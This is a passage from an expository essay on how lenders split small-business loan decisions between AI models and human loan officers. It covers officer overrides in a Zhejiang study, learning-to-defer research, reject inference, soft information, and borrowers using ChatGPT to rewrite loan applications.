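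Lending more can be a contribution, since a lender with idle money profits from any sound loan, and clients with higher limits probably borrow more. Chen and colleagues also tried the opposite assumption, that clients borrow the same amount unless the AI's limit prevents it. Under that assumption, most of the links they had found between soft information and profit were too weak to distinguish from chance.

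The interest rate assigned to refused applicants matters even more, because it determines whether the average is a gain or a loss. In their December 2025 draft, Chen and colleagues used the rate the AI had proposed for each applicant, including those it wanted to refuse. The AI's average profit was 13,377 yuan, and the officers' was 223 yuan lower. The April 2026 revision instead gives refused applicants the average rate on the previous month's loans, which produces the 1,044-yuan gain. The officers' profit is 13,153 yuan in both versions.

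The change is reasonable because some of the AI's proposed rates were so high that clients might have declined them, and money withheld from a refused applicant would have gone to someone else. But the revised method still uses the refused applicant's own repayment record for that money. If the applicant defaulted, the method counts the AI's hypothetical loan as a default too, even though the AI had recommended making no loan.

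Liu, discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man* at a conference, called its assumption about defaults the most troubling. It implies that the AI's choice of amount, rate and term doesn't affect who defaults, which is hard to reconcile with using an AI to set them. It also hides the worst mistakes an officer can make. If a workshop could have repaid 80,000 yuan but collapses under 160,000, the officer caused the default, but the method counts a default against the AI too.

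The error could also favour the AI. A longer term and a lower rate make each instalment smaller, and some clients may have repaid only because an officer gave them those terms. About 16 percent of the loans fell at least ten days behind, so even a modest effect of the terms on defaults, in either direction, could outweigh an average gain of 0.209 percent. Because the lender assigns applications at random, Liu's earlier comparison of generous and strict officers would also give a partial check here, though the result would be imprecise with only 24 officers.

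### What raised and lowered the officers' contribution

Chen and colleagues also asked when officers did better or worse relative to the AI. Officers justify each decision in a written comment, and these comments gave the researchers a rare record of soft information. One officer noted that a client had a lawsuit pending "but he is the plaintiff". Another explained that a large customer gave a client credit under an arrangement that the online credit report did not show. An automated system might treat the lawsuit as a warning and miss the arrangement.

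The table gives the estimated difference in the officers' contribution, in yuan per 100,000 yuan borrowed, between loans with each feature and loans without it. The figures in italics could easily be due to chance.

| Feature of the loan | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment by the officer | +366 | *+263* | +479 |
| Comment on business prospects | +215 | *+22* | +466 |
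| Comment on family support | +460 | *+204* | +787 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +440 | +404 | +483 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +219 | +267 | *+154* |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −998 | −1,569 | *−306* |
| Customer officer in a remote area | −596 | −884 | *−203* |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −700 | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1,465 | −1,324 | −1,718 |
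| Officer asks for documents the AI has processed | −481 | −353 | −737 |
| Approval in the busiest hours | −233 | *−1* | −603 |
| Approval around a public holiday | −385 | *−221* | −846 |

Soft information was associated with better results, and in the December draft its benefit was generally greater where the officer had overridden a recommended refusal. The case for letting the officer decide depends on its benefit in those decisions. For example, a son's promise to share the interest payments appears in no database, yet it affects whether the lender gets paid.

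The penalties were mostly larger than the benefits. Officers did worse with borrowers from their own province. Borrowers were assigned at random, so officers could not have sought them out, which suggests favouritism. Officers also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than usual for that point in the day. The company added to the pressure to approve loans with a large screen that showed each officer's approvals in real time. In the December draft, officers contributed less when they matched or undercut the interest rate the customer officer had suggested, perhaps as a favour to a colleague.

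The largest penalty is harder to interpret. Officers did worse when the borrower had loans from other lenders. The December draft attributes this to such cases being complex. The April revision attributes it to algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's recommendation even when it is better than one's own judgement. Some officers plainly held that attitude. The presentation by Chen and colleagues quotes the view that "we have better judgement than the model". But the data record only that the borrower had other loans, so any account of the officer's state of mind is a guess.

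To address the worry about defaults, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on loans that did not default, and most of the pattern remained. This offers limited reassurance, because when every borrower in the sample repays, an officer can do worse than the AI only by lending less or charging less, and every extra yuan lent looks like good judgement. The test cannot show whether a comment about family support helped the officer tell who would repay.

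Together, the twelve features, the month, the industry and the officer's identity explain only 3 percent of the variation in the officers' contribution. The features are useful for deciding how to manage officers in general, but of little help in predicting whether a particular override will be worthwhile.

### When the lender began counting defaults

Until July 1, 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating officers. They received a salary and a bonus, and those who approved more loans were likely to get a larger bonus. From that date, the company's evaluations gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on that officer's loans over the previous 12 months.

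The penalty for a shared home province fell from 1,569 to 306 yuan per 100,000, and the penalty for remote customer officers also shrank. Comments on family support and business prospects became much more valuable. An officer whose evaluation depends on repayment has less reason to do favours and more reason to check whether the borrower's family will really help.

The same change seems to have made the work more tiring. In the first half of the year officers did no worse in the busiest hours, but in the second half they lost 603 yuan per 100,000 then. The penalty for falling behind colleagues also grew, presumably because the number of approvals still made up half the evaluation. Officers now had to weigh each case more carefully while keeping up the pace. A lender that adopts this kind of evaluation probably needs to lower its volume targets too, or at least switch off the screen.

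The study compared lending before and after the new policy, and no group of officers stayed on the old one. The officers had also gained six months' experience, and the loans differed. The study includes only loans that had ended, so those from late 2024 had less time to qualify and were probably shorter on average. The fall in the hometown penalty is large enough to take seriously, but the new policy may not explain all of it.

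### The refusals nobody counted

The Zhejiang study includes only loans that an officer approved. When an officer met an applicant, distrusted the story and refused a loan that the AI had recommended, the company may have avoided a bad loan or lost a good client. Neither outcome appears in the profit figures. The average could understate the officers' value if they are good at spotting trouble, and overstate it if they are too suspicious.

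Liu points out that the missing refusals also affect the findings on soft information. Officers may approve a doubtful applicant only when they hear something encouraging, such as a relative's offer of help. The comments on approved loans are then mostly good news, and the data leave out cases where the officer heard the same good news and still refused. Liu expects this to make soft information look more valuable than it is. The missing refusals probably make the agency problems look smaller than they are, because the officers most inclined to do favours also refuse the fewest applicants.

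Liu suggests reporting the share of AI-approved applications that the officers refused, to show how serious the problem is. If the share is below 5 percent, the gap matters little, but at 20 or 30 percent the findings need much stronger caveats. Liu also proposes comparing applicants whose risk scores fall just above or below the AI's approval cutoff. These applicants are nearly alike in everything the AI measured, so if the officers' comments predict which of them repay, the officers have information that the AI lacks.

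## The case for dividing applications between machine and officer

The officers in Zhejiang spent about half an hour with every applicant, regardless of how risky the AI had rated the business. Some of those meetings probably could not have changed the decision. A lender that uses routing lets the machine decide the clear cases and sends officers only the applications where a review might reverse the machine's decision. The number of applications officers review depends on how much they find out, what their time costs and how large the loans are.

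### What a review is worth

Suppose again that the grocer's 20,000-dollar loan earns 10 percent if the grocer repays and loses 60 percent if not, so the lender breaks even at a default probability of 14.3 percent. For 150 dollars, an officer can visit the shop, call a supplier and form an opinion based on information the model has not used. Officers form a favourable opinion of 70 percent of the borrowers who would repay and 30 percent of those who would default.

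If the model puts the default probability at *p*, a favourable opinion lowers it to

0.3*p* / (0.3*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*))

This equals 14.3 percent when *p* is 28 percent. Above 28 percent, the borrower is still too risky even if the officer is impressed. An unfavourable opinion raises the probability to

0.7*p* / (0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*))

This equals 14.3 percent when *p* is about 6.7 percent. When *p* is lower, the loan is worth making even if the officer has doubts. A review can therefore change the decision only when *p* is between about 6.7 and 28 percent.

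The review also has to earn back its cost. If the lender follows the officer's opinion, it lends to 70 percent of the good borrowers and 30 percent of the bad ones, and its expected profit per dollar requested is

0.7(1 − *p*) × 0.10 − 0.3*p* × 0.60 = 0.07 − 0.25*p*

The 150-dollar review costs 0.0075 per dollar of the loan. When *p* is above 14.3 percent, the lender would otherwise refuse and earn nothing, so the review pays if 0.07 − 0.25*p* exceeds 0.0075, which is true when *p* is below 25 percent. When *p* is below 14.3 percent, the lender would otherwise approve and earn 0.10 − 0.70*p*. The review adds 0.45*p* − 0.03 to that, which exceeds 0.0075 when *p* is above about 8.3 percent.

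A review adds the most value when the lender would otherwise expect to break even on the loan. It then adds 0.07 − 0.25/7, or about 3.43 cents per dollar lent, which is about 686 dollars on the grocer's loan before subtracting the review's 150-dollar cost. Even in this best case, a review costs more than it adds on any loan smaller than about 4,375 dollars (150/0.0343).

| Loan size | A 150-dollar review pays if *p* is between |
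|---|---|
| 5,000 dollars | 13.3% and 16.0% |
| 10,000 dollars | 10.0% and 22.0% |
| 20,000 dollars | 8.3% and 25.0% |
| 200,000 dollars | 6.8% and 27.7% |

The range also depends on how well the officer can tell good borrowers from bad ones. If officers favoured 60 percent of good borrowers and 40 percent of bad ones, a review of the 20,000-dollar loan would pay for itself only when the chance of default was between 11.9 and 17.5 percent.

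### Close calls, large loans and strange businesses

A lender should send its officers the applicants whose chance of default is near its break-even point, because an officer's opinion can change the decision on them. A common rule for human review instead picks the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. For a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*) measures that uncertainty, and it peaks when *p*, the chance of default, is 50 percent. The lender should refuse applicants at that level without a review, since even a favourable opinion would only lower the chance to 30 percent, which is still too high.

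Lenders have to consider loan size separately from default probability, because two applicants with the same probability may need different treatment. At a 12 percent probability of default, an officer's review is worth its cost on a 20,000-dollar loan but not on a 5,000-dollar one. A very large default can also endanger a small bank, and a calculation of average profit does not account for that risk.

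Neither test helps if *p* itself is wrong. A model trained on shops and workshops might give an oyster farm a default probability of 4 percent because its bank balance looks like a safe grocer's. Perhaps half of such farms have a 2 percent chance of default and the other half 30 percent, for an average of 16 percent. The lender would approve them all automatically and lose money. To catch such cases, the lender needs to measure how much an applicant differs from the borrowers in the training data.

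*Neutralizing Structural Inequality in the Nigerian FinTech Sector* (2026) proposes a way to divide cases in payment fraud detection. Transactions with noisy data, often caused by network trouble, go to an analyst, and unfamiliar ones go to a supervisor. Lending also needs different reviewers for these two problems, because more facts may settle a noisy application, while an unfamiliar one, such as an oyster farm's, needs someone who knows the business.

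The routing rules that lenders have documented are cruder. Many go by loan size, and in the FDIC's survey large banks were far more likely to automate approval for small business loans than for large ones. One well-documented rule used credit scores. It came from the Small Business Administration (SBA), the US agency that guarantees part of many small-business loans. Every application in its 7(a) Small Loans programme began with a credit-score screening, according to Detweiler and Verbeck's *SBA to Sunset FICO SBSS for Small Loans*. In 2025 the SBA raised the minimum score from 155 to 165, so a firm scoring 160 went from passing to failing with no change in its business. A rule with a middle range would have sent that firm to a person both times. The SBA stopped using the score on March 1, 2026, and changed its underwriting procedures to work without it, according to its *Sunset of SBSS Score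 for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026).

### Learning which cases to hand over

The worked example assumes that the lender knows how good its officers are. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) estimated this case by case for doctors who examine retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The doctors made errors on about 5.5 percent of images and the algorithm on 4 percent. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5 percent.

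Raghu and colleagues trained one network to predict where the algorithm would err and another to predict where doctors would. They then ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions and gave the algorithm those where its advantage was greatest. Part of the gain came from the roughly 5 percent of images on which doctors were more reliable. The rest came from using the time saved to get more doctors' opinions on the remaining images. A lender gets that second benefit only if officers spend the time they save on doubtful applications, not if it cuts staff to save on wages.

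The algorithm in that study took no account of the doctors when it learned to diagnose. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the two parts together: a classifier, which makes predictions, and a rejector, which decides whether to use the prediction or ask the expert. If all errors cost the same, the best rule is to ask the expert whenever

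P(expert is right | case) ≥ P(model is right | case)

A lender would have to compare expected costs instead, because a bad approval on the grocer's loan costs six times as much as a wrong rejection. The method allows for unequal costs and for a charge each time the expert is consulted.

Joint training matters because a model has limited capacity. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of two groups of cases that a simple model cannot fit at the same time. If the expert is always right about the larger group, the model should concentrate on the smaller one, even though this makes it worse on average. Similarly, a lender whose officers know restaurants well could let its model specialise in everything else. The expert may also have information that the model lacks. The rejector can still learn where that information tends to help if it is trained on past cases that include both the expert's answer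 and the correct one.

Later work drops the assumption that an expert is always available and equally good. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* by Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) adjusts the threshold for human review to the length of the queue, because each new case delays the others. On the grocer's loan, if a backlog raised the full cost of a review from 150 to 400 dollars, the range worth reviewing would shrink to between 11.1 and 20 percent.

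Reviewers also get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop with 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Their system tracks an expert's recent record and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy starts to fall. It outperformed ordinary deferral in tests with simulated experts. A lender would struggle to copy it, because a bad loan may not default until the year after it is approved. The lender would have to judge fatigue by hours worked or the number of files handled.

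### Who should have the final say

Routing also affects how hard officers work. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer that can give the final decision to a person or a machine. In lending terms, the machine finds the lender's best option with probability *E*. The officer finds the officer's own preferred option with probability *e*, which rises with effort. The officer's preferred option gives the lender a share *α* of what the lender's best option would. The lender's best option gives the officer a share *β* of what the officer's preferred option would. The party with authority uses its own option if it finds one, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion.

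In the simplest version of the model, the officer's effort, *e*, is 1 − *Eβ* with authority and 1 − *E* without it. Officers try harder when they have authority, and less hard as the machine improves. The lender's payoff is *eα* + (1 − *e*)*E* if the officer has authority and *E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* if the machine has it. The table shows the payoffs for *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result for the lender.

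| Arrangement | Officer's effort | Lender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Machine with *E* = 0.6, officer decides | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Machine with *E* = 0.6, machine decides | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Machine with *E* = 0.9, officer decides | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Machine with *E* = 0.9, machine decides | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The mediocre machine leaves the lender worse off than no machine, because the officer's reduced effort loses more than the machine adds. Real officers don't find their preferred option every time, so the first row overstates how well they do, but the effect does not depend on that. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sometimes prefer a less reliable machine. It may even prefer one whose choices the employee dislikes. For example, a system could refuse the loan whenever the officer has not done the work, costing the officer a bonus.

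Routing applications by type is a less perverse solution. Athey and colleagues allow authority to depend on facts that everyone can observe, such as whether a shop is new. If a machine is 90 percent reliable on established shops and 60 percent on new ones, then with the numbers in the table, it should decide on the established shops, and an officer should decide on the new ones without seeing its recommendation.

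Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied a similar question in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, using an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. But showing the predictions added almost nothing to the gain from automating the confident cases. The researchers also found that people made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, a problem avoided by automating those cases. Unlike fact-checkers, loan officers can visit an applicant's shop, so the experiment probably understates what they could add to the model's estimate.

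*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who treat a machine's prediction as independent of what they already know. A loan officer who does this while working from the same file as the model can count one warning twice, for example by noticing falling deposits and then treating a high risk score based on those deposits as further evidence. In the paper's analysis, once the AI is good enough, it does better alone than with a person using its advice. If the two share most of their information, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the person. Lenders should therefore choose applications for review based on what an officer could find out beyond what is in the file.

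Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, object that splitting cases between people and machines is impossible where a person must make the final decision, and that it may lose the benefit of combining what each knows. The first objection matters wherever the law limits automatic refusals. The second is weaker if officers see the model's estimate on the cases they receive, though they may then make less effort.

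### The repayments nobody sees

A refused loan has no repayment record, whereas a retinal photograph has a correct diagnosis whether or not a doctor looks at it. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, uses the term "selective labels" for decisions like lending, where the outcome appears only after one of the possible choices. The lender in the worked example could not measure the 70 and 30 percent directly, because borrowers who make an unfavourable impression don't get a loan. It also could not check whether the applicants it refuses automatically at 28 percent are that risky.

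If a model underestimates the risk of lending to oyster farms, the lender discovers the error when loans default, but if the model overestimates the risk, the lender refuses every oyster farm and never discovers the error. Saketos and colleagues describe the reverse problem for a language model that answers questions. Only human review reveals the right answer in that setting, so early overconfidence in the model can persist.

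*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) provides rare evidence of how much accepted applicants can differ from applicants as a whole. Monedo, an online lender that made very small consumer loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally refuse. Of these, 66 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of the applicants it had accepted in the usual way. In a separate simulation, when a model was tested only on accepted applicants, 1.4 percent of the loans it approved appeared to be bad. Among new applicants, the figure was 21 percent. A lender that used the first test to set its limit for automatic approval could approve far too many bad loans.

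A lender cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and officers' overrides make this gap in the data harder to correct. Suppose two grocers have identical records, and an officer refuses one because of a remark that nobody writes down. Nothing in the data explains the refusal, so the lender cannot assume that the refused grocer would have repaid like the accepted one. Routing only some applications to officers limits the problem, because a known rule decides all the others. It also helps if officers record why they refused an application.

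### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders can try to fill the gap with reject inference, in which they estimate how refused applicants would have repaid and add the estimates to the training data. The obvious method, scoring those applicants with the existing model, is circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) used a model built on approved Malaysian small businesses to score 264 rejected ones. The model rated 97 percent as high risk and none as low risk, which the paper treats as a sign that the rejections were not arbitrary. But nobody knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model agrees with the earlier decisions.

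Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's random sample to test nine correction methods, and only four ranked above ignoring the refused applicants. They measured the share of loans that would go bad if a lender accepted the safest 20 to 40 percent of applicants. That share was 23.9 percent when they ignored the refused applicants, 31.4 percent when they treated all of them as bad, and 22.1 percent with the best method, which they had designed themselves.

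That method first sets aside the refused applicants who differ most from accepted borrowers, because guesses about them would be poor, and those who differ least, because they add little. A simple model then labels only the cases with its most confident predictions, and a stronger model trains on the enlarged data. The steps repeat until the results stop improving. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate the gain at about $3 on a $375 loan.

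They found a much larger gain, about 29 dollars per loan, from using guesses about how refused applicants would have repaid to test a model instead of to train it. The lender draws a random outcome for each refused applicant, using the default probability from an existing score, and measures the model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Even with flawed guesses, the test was more realistic than one that left out refused applicants, so the lender could better choose how many applicants to accept.

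Reject inference cannot create the missing information about how refused applicants would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 consumer-credit applications to a German bank. Of these, 4,000 became loans, and 169 of the loans defaulted. The paper concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct, because very different default rates among the refused applicants would fit the same records.

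More data of the same kind would not show a lender how unobserved applicants would perform. Suppose, adapting an example from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), that a lender observes outcomes for a quarter of applicants, and half of those default. Predicting that everyone repays is then as accurate on the lender's records as predicting that everyone defaults. Across all applicants, predicting repayment is far better if the unobserved ones would all repay and far worse if they would all default. The lender could double or triple its records without learning which is true.

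### Lending in order to learn

The direct remedy is to approve some applicants who would normally be refused. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes the lender's choice between using clients to improve its risk estimates and treating them according to its current estimates. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies algorithms that select some job candidates to learn about them, and notes that credit scoring and loan approval pose the same problem.

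*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) warns that learning this way is expensive. Kozodoi and colleagues assume in their profit estimates that each loan is 375 dollars at 17.33 percent interest and that the lender loses half the amount owed in a default. On those terms, approving 1,967 applicants at random, with a 66 percent bad rate, would lose about 158,000 dollars. Business loans are much larger. If the grocer's lender approved 200 applicants who each had a 40 percent chance of defaulting, it could expect to lose 720,000 dollars.

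The lender would lose only about 76,000 dollars by lending to 200 applicants with a 17 percent risk of default, just past the break-even point, but it would learn nothing about riskier applicants. Smaller test loans would also cost less, though a borrower who repays 2,000 dollars might not be able to repay 20,000.

Choosing test cases well makes each one more informative. Mansouri hid the known repayment outcomes of a set of loans, then revealed about 16 percent of them. Revealing the outcomes where the uncertainty and the possible error were greatest removed a median 61 percent of the ambiguity about the model's largest errors, compared with 16 percent when the outcomes were chosen at random. A lender cannot look up the outcome of a loan it never made, but it can use the same principle to decide which refused applicants to approve as a test.

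Lenders can test the officers' reviews more cheaply by skipping some of them. At a default probability of 12 percent, the grocer's lender would normally pay for a review, but would approve the loan without one. If it skips the review for 200 randomly chosen applicants, it gives up about 330 dollars on each, or 66,000 dollars. If the model and the assumed 70 and 30 percent are right, about 24 of those loans will default, compared with 11 among 200 that an officer reviewed and approved. If the two groups default equally often, the reviews are not reducing defaults at that level of risk. The lender won't know until the loans have been repaid or have defaulted, and by then it may be using a different model.

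## Can a model learn what the officer knows?

In the worked example, a visit to the grocer was worth up to 686 dollars because it provided information that was not in the records. If software could obtain the same information more cheaply, the lender would have little reason to pay for the visit.

The claim that AI can handle soft information may mean that a model can process it once someone has written it down, that a model can collect it without an officer, or that borrowers will tell a machine what they would tell a person. The evidence that models can process soft information is reasonably good, but the evidence that they can collect it is thinner. Very little of the research on what people tell machines involves people who need a loan.

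### The loan officer in Little Rock

*Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2002) explains why large lenders make poor use of soft information even when their officers could gather it. In Stein's example, an officer in Little Rock may come to believe that the head of a small company is honest, prudent and hard-working, but cannot prove it in a report to a superior.

Suppose the officer has two units of money and two applicants, each equally likely to be good or bad. In this illustration, a good borrower earns the bank 10 on one unit and 18 on two, while a bad borrower earns it 2 on one unit. An officer who can tell good applicants from bad gives both units to the good one when only one is good, and earns 15 on average. Without that knowledge, the officer gives each applicant one unit and earns 12 on average, so the knowledge is worth 3.

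Suppose the officer works for a large bank that also lends in Tulsa. Head office cannot judge individual applicants, but it can tell when both of a town's applicants are good, and it sends that town all the money if the other town is weaker. The officer's knowledge matters only when Little Rock has one good applicant and one bad. In a quarter of those cases, both Tulsa applicants are good, so Tulsa gets all the money and the officer has nothing to lend. This reduces the value of the officer's knowledge from 3 to 2.25, so the officer has less reason to acquire it.

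If both officers always know their applicants, the two towns together earn 31 when head office moves money and 30 when it does not. But if officers judge their applicants successfully 90 percent of the time when they control the money, and less than about 64 percent of the time when they do not, the bank would earn more by leaving the money where it is.

Hard information reverses the effect on effort, because an officer who can document that the applicants are good can win more money for Little Rock and so has more reason to investigate. Where documentation is possible but laborious, Stein expects officers to document too much and write reports that are "very well-documented, but ultimately not terribly informative".

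The banking research Stein reviews fits the theory. Small-business lending tended to fall after a large bank bought a small one, and other local banks picked up many of the dropped loans, so those loans were probably not bad. Large banks relied mainly on standard criteria from financial statements, while small banks gave more weight to the borrower's character. But the average distance between small firms and their banks grew from 16 miles in the 1970s to 68 miles in the 1990s, and Stein expected small banks to lose some of their advantage if more of the information became hard information.

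Recording an officer's impression on a form does not solve the problem, because it loses the context that Liberti and Petersen describe. A lender could add a box marked "temporary fall in sales" to the grocer's file, but a tick would not show whether the officer saw the roadworks or took the grocer's word for them, or whether the officer expected the customers to return. An officer with a bonus for loan volume would also have a reason to tick the box if doing so made approval more likely.

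### Reading what the officer wrote

A written report keeps more of the context than a box on a form does. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, tested whether a model could use such reports. They studied 2,460 loans that a Chinese bank made to very small firms between December 2008 and July 2009, of which 60 defaulted. Loan officers had usually visited the business and then described their impression of the borrower, the borrower's intention to repay, and the firm's assets and debts. A separate underwriter read the report and decided whether to approve the loan.

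In February 2023 the researchers pasted each report into ChatGPT and asked which factors supported repayment and which could lead to default. They used BERT, an earlier language model, to convert each text into a list of 768 numbers, and trained a neural network on those numbers together with 18 recorded facts about the borrower and the loan.

The table gives two measures of how well the network predicted default. The AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so guessing would score 0.5. The precision-recall score is high when a model finds defaulters without flagging many good borrowers. Guessing would score about 0.02 here because defaults were rare.

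| Information given to the model | AUC | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | 0.616 | 0.086 |
| Recorded facts and the officer's report | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| Recorded facts and ChatGPT's version | 0.710 | 0.099 |

The officers' reports improved both scores, which is good evidence that they contained information missing from the recorded facts. Rewriting them with ChatGPT raised the AUC further but lost most of the gain in the other score. Wu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT removed noise and drew out risks, but also softened differences in wording between risky and safe borrowers. When they simulated rejecting between 70 and 165 of the 738 borrowers in the test, the rewritten reports did better than the originals. The originals may therefore have identified a few defaulters very clearly, while the rewritten reports ranked the other borrowers better.

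The test set contained only about 18 defaulters. Moving one of them from the bottom of the risk ranking to the top would change the AUC by about 0.056, more than the 0.043 that ChatGPT's rewriting added. The result needs repeating on a larger set of loans before a lender relies on it.

Officers wrote an average of 164 words about borrowers who later defaulted, compared with 210 about those who repaid. The fifteen words in their reports that most affected the predictions, including "honest" and "good", all lowered the predicted risk. ChatGPT wrote more about the later defaulters, and its lists of possible causes of default were more useful than its lists of strengths. In one case, the officer attributed late credit-card payments to the borrower being busy, but ChatGPT listed them as a risk. It also credited the borrower with "a stable social status", which does not appear in the printed extract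 of the officer's report.

This is evidence that a model can process soft information, but an officer still had to visit the business and write the report. In Zhejiang, Chen and colleagues found that officers' comments on family support and business prospects were associated with higher profits, but the officers first had to interview the applicants online.

Officers in 2008 also had no reason to write for a model. If a bank used their reports to set a score, officers who wanted a loan approved would soon learn to call the borrower honest. Retraining the model would reduce the weight on that word, but the bank would lose the information the word carried when officers used it sincerely.

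### Replacing the visit with the bank account

A lender may not need the officer's knowledge if other data predict default equally well. Card payments show how many customers the grocer has and when they come. Payments to wholesalers show how quickly the stock sells. A payment company that serves the whole street might see that takings fell at every shop in the same week and conclude, without knowing about the roadworks, that the cause was outside the grocer's control.

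Newswav's *Game-changing impacts of AI/ML in bridging the financial inclusion gap*, an industry account, describes how lenders check that a business is genuine. They look for the regular small purchases from suppliers, gradual growth, and trade-appropriate busy and quiet seasons that real micro-businesses tend to have. The account reports no test of how often this method is right.

*U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that the share of American banks using AI rose from 14 percent in 2017 to 43 percent in 2019. Banks that used more AI lent significantly more to distant small firms, about which they had less soft information. Because banks that adopt AI may differ in other ways, the researchers also used each bank's distance from AI vendors to help isolate the effect of AI.

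The banks' greater willingness to lend at a distance suggests that data can replace some of what a local officer provides, though the models need not have learned the same things. Transaction data cannot show cash sales that the grocer never deposits, a debt to a cousin, or a son's promise to help with the instalments. A lender with only a tax return can learn a great deal by talking to the grocer, but one that already has three years of daily transactions may learn only about the cousin and the son. This difference would also explain why Costello and colleagues found that suppliers' discretion helped mainly with obscure private customers.

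### Asking the borrower without an officer

Questionnaires can collect some information about character. Arráiz, Bruhn and colleagues (2018) worked with a large bank in Peru that gave small-business applicants a psychometric test, a questionnaire that measures personal traits, and offered loans to those who scored above a threshold. The researchers compared applicants on either side of the threshold, who were otherwise much alike. Among applicants with no credit history, passing raised the use of business loans by 54 percentage points, and repayment was no worse. Most of the extra borrowing came from other lenders. Passing did not change borrowing among applicants who already had a credit history.

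An AI interviewer could ask the grocer why takings fell in March, which a fixed test cannot do. *Truth Under Pressure* proposes such an interviewer for online lending. Because applicants can rehearse answers to standard questions, a language model would write new ones based on the details in each application. A second system would look for signs of lying. The system is a prototype, and a lender would need to know how often it mistakes a nervous applicant for a dishonest one.

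Research on AI interviews about other subjects gives some idea of what borrowers might say. In *MimiTalk* (2025), people spoke more frankly to an AI than to human interviewers about sensitive matters such as academic dishonesty, but the human interviewers obtained richer examples, including specific bad experiences. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) found a similar trade-off among 15 participants. Five said they were more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel observed or judged, but the accounts may have had less depth. When the bot asked several questions at once, people sometimes answered only the first.

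The human interviewers were better at obtaining the kind of detail a lender needs. "Sales were a little slow in spring" is much less useful than knowing which street closed, for how long, and which customers came back. Better AI interviewers may close the gap with human ones, since much of it seems to come from clumsy questioning.

The frankness is less likely to carry over to lending. The participants lost nothing by being candid, whereas a grocer who admits to owing money to a cousin may lose the loan. A borrower who knows the lender will score the conversation is also likely to feel observed. In laboratory experiments where people can earn money by lying, they tend to lie more to a machine than to a person. To find out what borrowers would do, a lender could randomly assign applicants to an officer or an AI interviewer, have both ask about the same subjects, and compare how well the answers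 predict repayment.

### When ChatGPT writes the application

Borrowers can use AI too, so a grocer who once wrote a few clumsy sentences about the business can now submit a polished page. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, estimated how this changes the information in the text. They used loan requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008 on Prosper, an American website where individuals asked other people for loans. Lenders funded 19,484 of the 231,144 requests, and 35 percent of those loans defaulted.

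Cong and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the requests to make the reasons compelling and the borrower sound trustworthy. The new versions were 18 percent longer and had 65 percent fewer spelling and grammatical errors per word. In a small test, people who did not know which version they were reading rated their willingness to lend 1.45 points higher on a ten-point scale for the rewritten version, even though the borrowers' finances had not changed.

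The researchers measured soft information by how much the text improved a lender's decisions:

soft information = *U*(text and recorded facts) − *U*(recorded facts)

Here *U* is either the AUC or the lender's return. Without any text, the best models achieved an AUC of 0.741 and a return of 14.4 percent. The table shows the results when a model designed to imitate a profit-seeking lender also used the text. Cong and colleagues calculated the error rates.

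| Scenario | AUC | Return | Bad approvals | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers write their own text | 0.750 | 23.9% | 6.8% | 21.7% |
| ChatGPT rewrites it, lender does not adapt | 0.742 | 14.5% | 15.1% | 18.9% |
| ChatGPT rewrites it, lender retrains its model | 0.750 | 20.6% | 12.2% | 19.9% |

The original text added 9.5 percentage points on the return measure. ChatGPT's rewriting reduced that gain to 0.1 points, and retraining the lender's model raised it to 6.2. Cong and colleagues attribute the loss to the rewritten requests being more alike.

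The rewriting also changed who was likely to get a loan. If lenders did not adapt, most borrowers had a better chance of funding, and those with high credit scores gained the most. Once lenders retrained, the average chance fell back close to its original level. Each borrower was still better off using ChatGPT, whatever the others did, so in the simulation everyone used it and lenders relied more on credit records. Borrowers with low scores lost their earlier advantage in conveying soft information. A small firm with a thin credit file could lose in the same way if its owner's account of the business no longer stood out.

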